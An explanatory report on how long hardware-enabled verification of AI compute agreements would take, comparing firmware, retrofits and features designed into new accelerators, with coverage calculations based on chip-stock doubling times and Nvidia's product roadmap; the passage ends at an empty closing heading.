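# Retrofitting AI Chips or Waiting for New Ones: How Long Hardware Verification Takes

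## What must be verified, and which chips must be changed

Hardware verification means examining the chips on which parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence train and run their models, to check whether they are keeping to the agreement. The agreement may be a treaty between states or a rule that a government imposes on its own companies. Most proposals need functions that the chips now in data centres lack or have only in a weak form. Adding these functions means either designing new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones, or altering the chips already in place. Which option is adequate, and how long it takes, depends on what the function must prove and who might try to defeat it.

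### Chips, servers and firmware

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia designs most of those in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. A server is a computer that combines a few accelerators with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a typical recent product, Nvidia's NVL72, which is a rack of 72 accelerators joined by very fast links. Each tray in the rack holds four accelerators, two CPUs and the cards that connect them to other racks. Data centres have one network for traffic between racks, another for access to storage and the internet, and a third for operators to manage the machines.

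These networks matter for verification because training a leading model takes many chips. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 on 2,048 chips of an H100 version with slower links. Each chip in such a run, viewed alone, mostly multiplies matrices.

Firmware is the low-level code that makes a device work, beneath the software that its owner installs. The owner can replace that software at will, but a chip with "secure boot" runs only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed.

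### Why agreements look to chips

Models, data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and hide. Computing power differs in three ways, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) takes from earlier work. Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold it, and anyone can count it in operations performed. The supply chain is also very narrow. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out.

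In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several places, will let many small sites do the work of one large one.

Distributed training also weakens the case for verifying through chips. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who holds that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling all such infrastructure. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with frontier methods. If it does, a verifier will have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and a larger share of the world's chips will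 need the feature.

### Three goals, from easier to harder

The least demanding goal is to know where the chips are. This may need no change to the hardware, because inspectors can visit a data centre, count the accelerators and install cameras. To check location remotely, servers at known places send messages to the chip, which signs each reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The hardware must prevent the owner from extracting the key, because another device could use it to answer in the chip's place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives a commercial reason for remote location checks, since owners could use them to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

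It is harder to establish that known chips are not being used in a large training run, meaning one that uses more than an agreed amount of computation, because the verifier needs a total over many chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

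A rough calculation shows roughly how complete the register must be. Over 54 days, 16,000 accelerators provide about 20.7 million chip-hours. Suppose the agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A forbidden run then takes 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the operator must account for at least 87% of the chip-hours. The limit on unexplained chip-hours must apply to all sites combined, because two data centres that each leave 2 million unexplained could split a run between them.

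This requires either a trustworthy count of operations on each chip or a limit on how chips connect. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 accelerators with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text, so the group can still serve users, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. Progress in distributed training threatens this method too, because it reduces the amount of data that chips must exchange.

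The most demanding goal is to verify exactly what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that to check most rules, a verifier must identify the models, data and code that a party used, and can then run whatever tests the agreement prescribes. The verifier has to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims and that there is no undeclared work. Confirming that a safety test was run on the same model that the public uses is a version of this problem.

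Hardware verification requires access to an accelerator's memory, the instructions that reach it or the traffic between chips, without revealing trade or state secrets to the verifier. Baker and colleagues list three technical approaches: security features inside the chip, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They expect all three to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance sooner.

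### Four levels at which a chip can change

Petrie and Aarne distinguish four kinds of modification by how deep they go.

Integrated hardware is the deepest approach, where the designer puts the governance feature on the silicon or on the circuit board around it. This gives the best view of what the chip does, and signals that never leave the chip are hard for an attacker to alter. But it requires the manufacturer's full help, takes years for each type of accelerator, and does nothing for chips already sold.

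Retrofitted hardware is made independently and added to a finished machine. It might go into a spare slot in the server or replace an existing part, such as the network card, which carries traffic to other servers. It can be used with existing chips and depends less on their designer, but the machine's owner may be able to disconnect it.

Firmware changes reprogram small processors already in the accelerator. For example, a modified chip might stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Installing the firmware doesn't require opening the server, but the manufacturer has to sign the new code, and the protection can be no stronger than the security built into the chip. Attackers have bypassed secure boot on some devices by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks the signature.

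Software is the quickest option because third parties can write it themselves. It runs on the CPUs that manage the accelerators and relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose hardware keys sign a record of what code was loaded. This signed record, called an attestation, can show what ran on a machine but cannot stop the owner from running something else.

So the faster a change arrives, the more it has to rely on protection designed for another purpose. But slower options aren't more secure in every respect. Firmware runs on the chip, where signals are harder to intercept than on an added board. Yet outside auditors may trust firmware less because they have to judge code on a proprietary processor, whereas a retrofitted device can be simple and fully open to inspection. Only the integrated route has to wait until new chips make up most of the stock.

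### Who might cheat, and how openly

How much security is enough depends on the adversary, by which engineers mean anyone who tries to get round the mechanism. Commercial chip security mostly assumes an attacker who comes in over the network. Here the attacker owns the building. Petrie and Aarne separate those who will cheat only if they can hide it from those prepared to do so in the open, and the distinction settles a good deal of the hardware. Their threat models come down to something like this:

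| Setting | Adversary | What restrains the adversary | Protection that may suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rule | A company, in secret | Few staff it can trust, whistleblowers, inspections | Existing chip security, better with tamper evidence |
| Treaty that verifies use | A state, in secret | Foreign intelligence, random inspections | Tamper evidence |
| Treaty that controls future use | A state, possibly in the open | The cost and difficulty of attacking each device | Tamper response |

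Tamper evidence means that an attack on the device leaves traces an inspector can find. Tamper response means that the device reacts to an attack by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Tamper evidence can be enough for verification, because a state that wants to pass as compliant loses if inspectors find broken seals, and it would struggle to open thousands of enclosures without leaving any. But tamper evidence does not stop a government that has decided to leave the treaty and keep its chips running. If the agreement is to bind future use, tamper response has to make the accelerator useless before the attacker gets past the controls.

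Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident casing could be faster to build, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism and could borrow from the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections. They also concede that state attackers can likely defeat today's best enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because some attacks involve far more devices than others. A thief who wants a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may need to open only one machine, while a state escaping a licensing scheme might have to alter thousands or millions.

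Ansari reaches a similar standard on engineering grounds. A state laboratory can edit the circuits of individual chips, but not at scale. The greater danger is that a state plants a flaw during design or manufacturing, so that every chip in a production run carries it. No casing protects against such a flaw, and guarding against it requires controlling the supply chain and letting rivals inspect the designs.

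### From on-chip governance to FlexHEG

The current proposals took shape within about eighteen months. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, made the general case in *Secure, Governable Chips*. CNAS observed that leading chips already contain much of what on-chip governance needs, but not in a form that withstands a determined owner. It proposed starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then moving to tamper-evident devices, and then to hardware that resists tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. The main near-term purpose was to enforce export controls, which CNAS covered again that December in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

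The researcher David Dalrymple conceived the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which had a more ambitious aim. *Memo* (2024) described it in August 2024 and set two conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without destroying the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Later that month, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a design. A small, openly documented processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, monitors what goes in and out, and can block or encrypt it. A secure enclosure surrounds both and disables the accelerator if anyone breaks in.

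By April 2025 the idea had become broader and more modest. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) now called the small processor a guarantee processor, with verification as its basic function and enforcement as an option. They were confident that some variant is technically feasible, but warned that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules are. Making enforcement optional helps planners, because a device that only has to verify can make do with tamper evidence. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues placed devices of this kind among several independent layers of verification, so that no single layer has to be perfect.

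### What a planner has to state first

Nobody can say how long hardware verification would take without first fixing the goal, the adversary and the coverage, meaning the share of the world's AI computing power that must have the feature. Coverage is the easiest of these to leave vague. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, so the required share depends on the size of the violation one fears. They cite the research institute Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. If all those chips were equally powerful, 90% coverage would still leave about 2 million without the feature, over a hundred times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. That may be tolerable if inspectors know where those chips are and can monitor them by other means, but plainly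 not if the chips are at hidden sites.

Which chips must be changed depends on what must be verified. A government that wants to know where its exported chips are, and expects smugglers rather than a hostile state, can start with software and firmware on accelerators already in use. A treaty meant to stop any state from ever training above a limit needs tamper response, which requires new hardware in or around nearly every existing accelerator.

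## How long new chips take to displace old ones

When a governance feature comes only with new chips, the share of chips that have it rises as new chips are added or old ones are discarded. While the total stock is growing quickly, nearly all of the rise comes from added chips, so the stock's doubling time alone gives a fair first estimate of how fast coverage will rise.

### The basic calculation

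Start the clock on the day the first compliant chips ship. Suppose that from then on every new chip complies, that owners retire nothing, and that the computing power of the stock doubles every T months. The amount of legacy computing power then stays the same while the total grows. After T months legacy chips make up half of the stock, after 2T a quarter, and in general after t months:

legacy share = 2^(−t/T)

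coverage = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

Coverage reaches a target p at time t = T × log₂(1/(1 − p)), where T is the doubling time. Reaching 50% takes one doubling time, 90% takes 3.3 and 99% takes 6.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes as long as reaching 90%.

| Doubling time | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 30 months | 60 months |
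| 10 months | 10 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 80 months | 159 months |

### Which doubling time to use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is a broad public count of the stock, covering chips shipped by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed in 8-bit operations per second. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The main case below uses this nine-month doubling time.

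That figure describes new chips, whereas the formula needs the growth rate of the whole stock. The two rates would be equal if sales had grown steadily for long enough, but additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed for the H100. After such a surge, the stock is small compared with current sales, and for a while it grows faster than sales do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold. Tripling in a year means doubling in 7.6 months, so nine months is slightly pessimistic for the near future and about right for the longer run, if growth holds.

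Other published doubling times are shorter or longer because they cover different periods and sets of chips. Using sales up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. That is a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of six to eight months. An older Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia shows 2.3-fold growth a year since 2019, or a doubling every ten months.

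The doubling time also depends on how computing power is measured. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares two measures over one year. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, while capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. On the agent measure, the doubling time is about five and a half months, and old chips' share of the total shrinks much faster. A treaty that counts capacity to run models would therefore reach its coverage target sooner than one that counts raw operations, even with the same chips installed.

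These rates may not last. Yearly capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and Epoch sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that. If spending stopped growing now but chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, Epoch's figure for past improvement, additions would grow only 1.3-fold a year. Reaching 90% coverage would then take almost five years instead of two and a half.

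### Slow starts, retirement and non-compliant producers

Nvidia's new chips have displaced its older ones over several quarters. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Hopper chips (the H100 and related models) made up 8% of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the third quarter of 2022, when they first went on sale. Three quarters later, their share was 87%. The next generation, Blackwell, started at 41% in late 2024 and reached 95% in its fourth quarter of sales.

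Every old-design chip that ships during such a ramp adds to the legacy stock. If the compliant share of shipments rises in a straight line from zero to 100% over R months, the legacy stock grows by a factor of (2^(R/T) − 1)/(ln 2 × R/T). For a twelve-month ramp and a nine-month doubling time, the factor is 1.64, which delays every later date by about six and a half months. The delay from a ramp is a little more than half the ramp's length.

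Chips also take time to enter service after they are sold. Epoch estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took around three months, and later that year that it took weeks. If coverage includes only running chips, installation may add another one to six months.

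The retirement of old chips helps the planner, but there is little evidence on how long chips stay in service. Epoch AI estimates service life only as "several years", notes that the exact figures are controversial, and thinks that many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in use. OpenAI rents most of its chips on long contracts, which keep them in its fleet for multiple years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Rental prices also suggest long service lives, because owners who can rent out old chips for more have little reason to scrap them. Epoch AI reported that by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in a year of tight supply.

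Suppose that each chip works for L months and then stops. With steady growth the legacy share becomes:

legacy share = (2^(−t/T) − 2^(−L/T)) / (1 − 2^(−L/T)), for t up to L

If chips last an assumed five years and the stock doubles every nine months, coverage reaches 90% after 29 months, compared with 30 if no chips are retired. The difference is small because chips old enough to retire are a small part of a fast-growing stock. Retirement has a larger effect on the 99% date, moving it from 60 months to 51. If the stock doubles only every 24 months, retirement brings the 90% date forward from 80 months to 47. A planner who expects slow growth therefore needs a good estimate of service life, and nobody seems to have published one.

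Finally, some producers may not comply. If a share c of new computing power has the feature, coverage after t months is c × (1 − 2^(−t/T)), which never exceeds c. Reaching a target p takes T × log₂(c/(c − p)) months, which grows without limit as c falls towards p. Reaching 90% coverage takes 34 months if c is 97% and 50 months if c is 92%. If c is 90%, coverage approaches 90% but never reaches it.

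The value of c depends on who stays outside. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. If all chips bound for China lacked the feature, a 90% target would be out of reach. If only Huawei refused, c would be nearer 97%, since its chips made up about 3.4% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025.

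With a nine-month doubling time, the simple estimate for reaching 90% coverage is 30 months. Including a twelve-month ramp, a three-month installation delay, a five-year service life and c at 97% raises it to about 42 months.

### Checking the formula against Nvidia's generations

The older series from Epoch AI gives each generation's share of installed Nvidia computing power, so it can be used to test how quickly past generations displaced older chips. Volta dates from 2017, Ampere from 2020 and Hopper from 2022.

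| End of year | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | 0% |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Petrie and Aarne concluded from these data in 2025 that the old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. They allow another one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They note that slower growth in the stock of chips would lengthen the estimate.

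The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years comes with no stated coverage level, but past chip transitions suggest roughly 90 to 96%. Ampere first appears in the series in the second quarter of 2020. Volta's share was down to 11% in early 2023, less than three years later, and to 4% a year after that. The formula gives the same percentages. At a ten-month doubling time, the legacy share is 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. The range is therefore too short for a planner who wants 99% coverage.

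According to Epoch's summary of the same data, a generation falls below half of the total around four years after its *own* introduction. A planner has to count from the launch of the next generation instead, and by that measure the old chips fell below half much sooner. For example, Ampere overtook Volta little more than a year after launching.

Newer sales data support the range. By the end of September 2025, after four quarters of sales, Blackwell made up about half of all Nvidia computing power (51% using the earlier series for chips older than Hopper). If that total then doubles every nine months and sales of older designs stop, the pre-Blackwell share falls to 10% in mid-2027 and 4% in mid-2028, which are 2.7 and 3.7 years after the first Blackwell sales. These projections depend on continued growth. Nvidia had still booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that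 ended in July 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and a lull between generations could explain them.

### Confidential computing after three years

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper and kept it in Blackwell. In this mode, the accelerator joins the CPU's trusted execution environment, encrypts the data that pass between the two, and can attest to its own configuration. Nobody required the feature, but it came with each new generation, so its spread shows how quickly a security feature reaches users through ordinary sales.

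Epoch AI's sales table shows that Nvidia had sold about 10.3 million H100-equivalents of Hopper and Blackwell chips by the end of September 2025, three years after the first Hopper sales. The table starts in 2022, so the figure for earlier chips comes from the older Nvidia series, which still included about 0.9 million H100-equivalents of them at the end of 2024. By these figures, Hopper and Blackwell made up 92% of Nvidia's computing power. The simple formula predicts 94% with a nine-month doubling time.

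The close match is partly luck. After one year, Hopper made up only 17% of Nvidia's installed computing power, compared with the 60% the formula predicts. It fell far behind the prediction because of its slow ramp, then caught up because of the exceptional growth of 2023 and 2024. A feature launched when the market is growing more slowly may not catch up in the same way.

Across all designers, however, chips with Nvidia's confidential computing held around 60% of the world total, which was about 17 million H100-equivalents at that date. These estimates are rough, and the uncertainty for individual chips often spans a factor of two. Nvidia sold 61% of the computing power that the five tracked designers shipped in that quarter, so for a feature that only Nvidia offers, c is about 0.6 and coverage is already near its maximum. Waiting longer would not raise coverage unless Nvidia took sales from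 its rivals, and Google's chips at least have been keeping pace. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 0.8 million a year earlier.

The 60% also counts chips that *have* the feature, whether or not anyone switches it on. A treaty would have to require its use.

### When growth stops, or production does

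If factories make the same amount of computing power every year, the legacy share falls only as old chips retire. If each chip lasts L years, the oldest 1/L of the stock retires each year and compliant chips replace it. The legacy share therefore falls linearly, to 1 − t/L after t years, and reaches zero after L years. With a five-year life, compliant chips make up 50% of computing power after two and a half years and 90% after four and a half.

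A freeze on output at today's rate is a milder case at first. When sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, factories make about as much computing power in thirteen months as the whole existing stock contains. Half the stock would therefore comply after thirteen months. Coverage would take a little over four years to reach 90% if chips last five years, because most legacy chips would be young at the time of the freeze and would not wear out in large numbers until then.

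If an agreement halts all chip production, no compliant chips arrive to replace the old ones, and legacy chips remain 100% of a stock that slowly wears out. Retrofits would then be the only way to add hardware features. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a halt a feasible last resort, because only a handful of fabs (chip factories), packaging plants and suppliers would have to stop. Where verification gives too little assurance, they propose switching chips off and continuously checking that they stay off, which requires no new feature on the chip.

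States frightened enough to stop making chips are also likely to want strong verification, but by stopping they give up the option of building it into new chips and can rely on built-in verification only if compliant chips already dominate the stock when they sign. A tight cap on production has nearly the same effect. At a tenth of today's output, new chips would need eleven years to match the computing power of the legacy stock, so the old chips would wear out first.

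An exemption could avoid the conflict by letting factories keep producing compliant chips if owners destroy an equal amount of legacy computing power. Once a compliant design existed, a complete exchange would take about thirteen months of world production at today's rate and add no capacity. Inspectors would also have to confirm the destruction of millions of chips.

### What a retrofit is worth

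If a retrofit programme modifies a fraction f of the legacy computing power at the start, the unmodified legacy share after t months is (1 − f) × 2^(−t/T), where T is the doubling time in months. Every coverage target is then reached T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months earlier. With a doubling time of nine months, modifying half of the legacy computing power saves nine months, modifying three quarters saves 18, and modifying 90% saves 30, which is the entire wait for 90% coverage without a retrofit.

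This holds only if new chips comply from the first day. Suppose instead that a programme modifies 90% of today's chips while the integrated feature is still three years from production. The stock grows sixteenfold over those three years, and if nobody retrofits the new chips, coverage falls from 90% to under 6%. So a retrofit programme that starts before the new design is ready has to modify each new shipment too, at a pace that doubles every nine months and peaks just before the integrated feature enters production.

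Saturation is measured in computing power, but technicians have to work on individual machines, and computing power is spread very unevenly across them. Of the roughly 19 million accelerators in Epoch AI's sales table up to September 2025, Blackwell chips made up 12% by number and 35% by computing power. Google's TPU v5e, a small chip from 2022 to 2025, also made up 12% by number, but under 3% by computing power. Every Blackwell, H100 and H200 together made up about a third of the world's chips, and modifying them all would have covered about 60% of its computing power.

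Newer chips are worth modifying first, even when they are no more powerful than older ones, because they will stay in use longer. This matters most when production is flat. In that case, if chips last five years, modifying the newest half of the stock brings 90% coverage forward by two and a half years. Modifying a random half brings it forward by only six months, because many of those chips were about to be retired anyway.

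### Share against absolute quantity

All of these figures are shares, and the old chips' share can shrink without any of them going out of service. Buyers had acquired 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If every later chip complied and the stock doubled every nine months, those 20 million would make up 5% of a stock of 400 million after 39 months. Apart from any that had worn out, they would still compute as fast as ever, and they would amount to nearly twelve times the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

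If training runs were limited to 10²⁵ operations, 1% of those legacy chips, or 200,000, could together reach the limit in about fourteen hours, at the earlier assumption of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. Real training runs get less out of each chip, but even at a third of that speed the run would take about two days.

The right measure depends on how the agreement defines a violation. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years applies to frontier development, where the computing power required keeps rising and old chips stop being competitive. If the agreement is meant to keep any party from getting ahead of the rest, old chips' share of total computing power is a sensible measure. If it forbids anything above a fixed number of operations, the absolute amount of computing power in old chips matters, and adding new chips does not reduce it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the computing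 power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, in which case the same old chips become more of a threat each year.

In the basic formula, 90% coverage takes 30 months whether the first compliant chip ships now or in 2030, but every nine months of delay doubles the legacy stock that someone must eventually modify, watch or scrap. In May 2026, Epoch expected that year's growth to be similar to the threefold growth of 2025. At that rate, a programme whose first compliant chips ship at the start of 2027 would begin with about 60 million legacy H100-equivalents instead of 20 million.

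## Designing the feature into a new accelerator

The coverage formulas measure time from the day the first compliant chips ship. If the feature has to be built into the silicon, that day probably comes two to three years after a manufacturer starts work on the feature, or later if the manufacturer has just closed its current design to changes.

### From specification to installed chips

The work starts with a specification of what the feature must measure or block and which attackers it must withstand. Architects decide where on the chip the feature sits, which signals reach it, and how much area and power it may use. Engineers then write the logic, simulate it, and lay out the transistors and wires. They add nothing after the design freeze, because each late change would force them to repeat layout and checking. When the checks are complete, they send the design to the factory, a step called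 tape-out.

The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils used to print a chip layer by layer, and produces a first batch of test chips. Engineers check these chips for faults, and if they find a serious one, they correct the design and wait for another batch. A packaging plant mounts the processor beside its memory stacks. Server makers and cloud companies then qualify complete machines, checking that they run reliably under real loads, while the factory builds up to volume production.

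Nvidia does not publish how long these stages take. Petrie and Aarne give about three years from design to rollout for a major architectural change, based on unnamed sources. There seems to be no public breakdown of those three years into architecture, layout and test chips, so any timetable with precise months for each stage is guesswork.

The later stages are easier to observe from outside. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented the six chips of the new Rubin system on stage in January 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The first production shipments came at least six months later, in the quarter that ran from late July to late October. Server qualification was much faster. Nvidia's large cloud customers put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation,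 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Rubin's ramp was the fastest in the company's history, but its $20 billion in revenue was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, and most sales still came from older designs.

Several stages overlap. Programmers can write firmware against a simulated chip, and server makers can design racks before the final silicon exists. Packaging plants have to expand long before they receive any chips. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a Chinese repost of supply-chain reports, TSMC plans to produce 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 with a chip-stacking process for Nvidia's Feynman generation, which is due only in the second half of 2028. Generations overlap too. A company that takes three years to design a chip and launches one every year has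 about three designs in progress at once.

Test chips can't be made until tape-out, and every correction to the silicon means another wait for the factory. Governments can most easily shorten the total time at the start, by writing the specification and having outside experts look for weaknesses in it before any manufacturer has agreed to build the feature.

### Lead times for the die, the board and the firmware

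A forum post from 2026 estimates how long it takes to change an accelerator at different levels. Changing the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits, takes more than two years. Adding a small controller to the circuit board could take a few months, and changing software or firmware takes between a few weeks and two months. These figures are informed guesses based on one author's experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, though the figure for the die is consistent with the three years that Petrie and Aarne cite.

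The estimate for boards covers only simple additions. The author warns that changing a board's memory configuration depends on memory supply, which is limited and inflexible. Firmware can change at almost any point in a chip's production, but changes to the die or board have to come early.

All three figures also exclude the work of finding a design that withstands attack. A manufacturer may be able to put a controller on a board within months, but proving that the owner cannot feed the controller false readings is a research problem with no set duration. The two-month figure for firmware applies only if the chip already has the hardware the new code needs.

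### Where a feature could enter Nvidia's roadmap

At its developer conference in March 2026, Nvidia scheduled Rubin for that year, a larger version called Rubin Ultra for 2027, and a new architecture called Feynman for 2028 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*, 2026). In November Nvidia added a Rubin chip for scientific simulation, also due in 2028. Nvidia began selling Blackwell in late 2024, so new architectures have been arriving about every two years. If that continues, the one after Feynman will arrive around 2030.

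The table applies the forum author's lead times to these dates for a programme that starts in November 2026.

| Product | Expected launch | Changes that could still reach its first chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Already shipping | None, though new firmware can reach chips already sold |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Firmware, perhaps a small controller on the board |
| Feynman | Second half of 2028 | Firmware and board; the die only if Nvidia can still accept changes |
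| Next architecture | About 2030 | Firmware, board and die |

It is probably too late to add the feature to Feynman's first dies. The forum author, writing before Rubin shipped, thought Feynman was the earliest chip whose die could be changed, and only if Nvidia could start immediately and already knew what to build. If the work started in November 2026 and took more than two years, it would finish at the very end of 2028 or later. According to the supply-chain reports, Nvidia is also already shifting engineers and suppliers towards Feynman, which suggests that its main features are close to settled.

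A later version of Feynman could still include the feature. Tape-outs for one generation are spread over years, as the same author points out, so a change that misses the first chips can be added partway through production. This would leave fewer unmodified chips than waiting until 2030. But Nvidia would have to tape out a revised die that it might not otherwise need, and sell two versions of the product for a while.

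In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a target of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that it could go into the very large data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. By their own three-year figure, a major change to the silicon begun that month would have arrived in 2028, after the target date.

### Missed freezes, failed parts and flawed silicon

A feature that misses the design freeze has to wait for the next design. The delay is about a year if the feature fits into a mid-generation product such as Rubin Ultra, and about two if it needs a new architecture. At the nine-month doubling time used earlier, the legacy stock grows 2.5-fold in one year and more than sixfold in two. Manufacturers have commercial reasons not to postpone a freeze for a late governance feature, because doing so would delay a product that brings in tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

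Parts other than the processor can also disrupt the schedule. In mid-2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had dropped the version of Rubin Ultra that combined four processor dies in one package. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026) describes the suspected cause, which Nvidia had not confirmed. The large package warps during manufacture, and a few micrometres of warping is enough to keep some chips from fully contacting the connections beneath them.

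A week later the same firm reported that Kyber, the rack designed to hold 144 of these processors, would be delayed from 2027 to 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket*, the problem was a large, hard-to-manufacture circuit board at the centre of the rack. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that NVIDIA called its roadmap "intact", while Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines and did not address the rack's delay. In its results of 17 November, NVIDIA again described the roadmap as on track.

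If these reports are right, a circuit board caused a year's delay, even though boards are usually easier to change. A planner can't assume that a board-level feature will be quick to add when the board is already at the limit of what factories can make. The dropped package is also evidence against designs that add another die to an already crowded package.

Flaws in the feature itself are harder to recover from. If engineers find one in the test silicon, they lose the time it takes to correct the design and make another batch. Some fixes change only the wiring, so the factory can reuse the masks for the transistor layers, but others need a complete new set of masks. If engineers find a flaw too late for the current product, the fix may have to wait for the next generation.

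The worst case is a flaw discovered after the chips are in data centres. Firmware updates can't repair a fault in fixed circuits, so every chip sold so far would become a legacy chip and coverage would have to be rebuilt. If every new chip has the feature and the stock doubles every nine months, an unfixable flaw found after a year would cut coverage from 60% to zero. This risk is a good reason to keep the fixed part of the feature small and put the rules in code that authorised parties can update. It is also a reason to pay outsiders to attack the design before tape-out, even at the risk of missing a freeze.

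### Reaching every leading design

Nvidia's dates don't settle the matter, because other companies also make chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the feature to all leading designs would take one to four years from the day manufacturers begin active work. They call this a rough estimate, and the only evidence they cite for it is the three-year figure for a major change. Ansari repeats a similar estimate from Aarne and colleagues, who allow leading chip firms 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

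Going by the forum author's figure, one year would be very fast for a new die. It is more plausible if the change needs no new processor silicon, or if the manufacturer has already prepared the block for other reasons. A designer that has just passed its design freeze would be expected to take about four years if it waits a year for the next opening and then needs three years.

A programme has to plan around the slower companies, because a feature on Nvidia's chips alone would leave coverage at around 60%. Google, Amazon and AMD each have their own architecture and freeze dates. If Nvidia shipped compliant chips in 2029 and Google followed in 2031, every TPU made in between would join the legacy stock. Buyers who disliked the feature could also buy from a supplier that did not yet have it, which is one reason to consider mandates that bind all manufacturers from the same date.

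If several companies used the same guarantee processor, auditors would have to examine it only once, and each company would only need to connect it to its own chip. Connecting it would still take considerable work, because the memory, networks and instructions differ between accelerators.

### What integration buys

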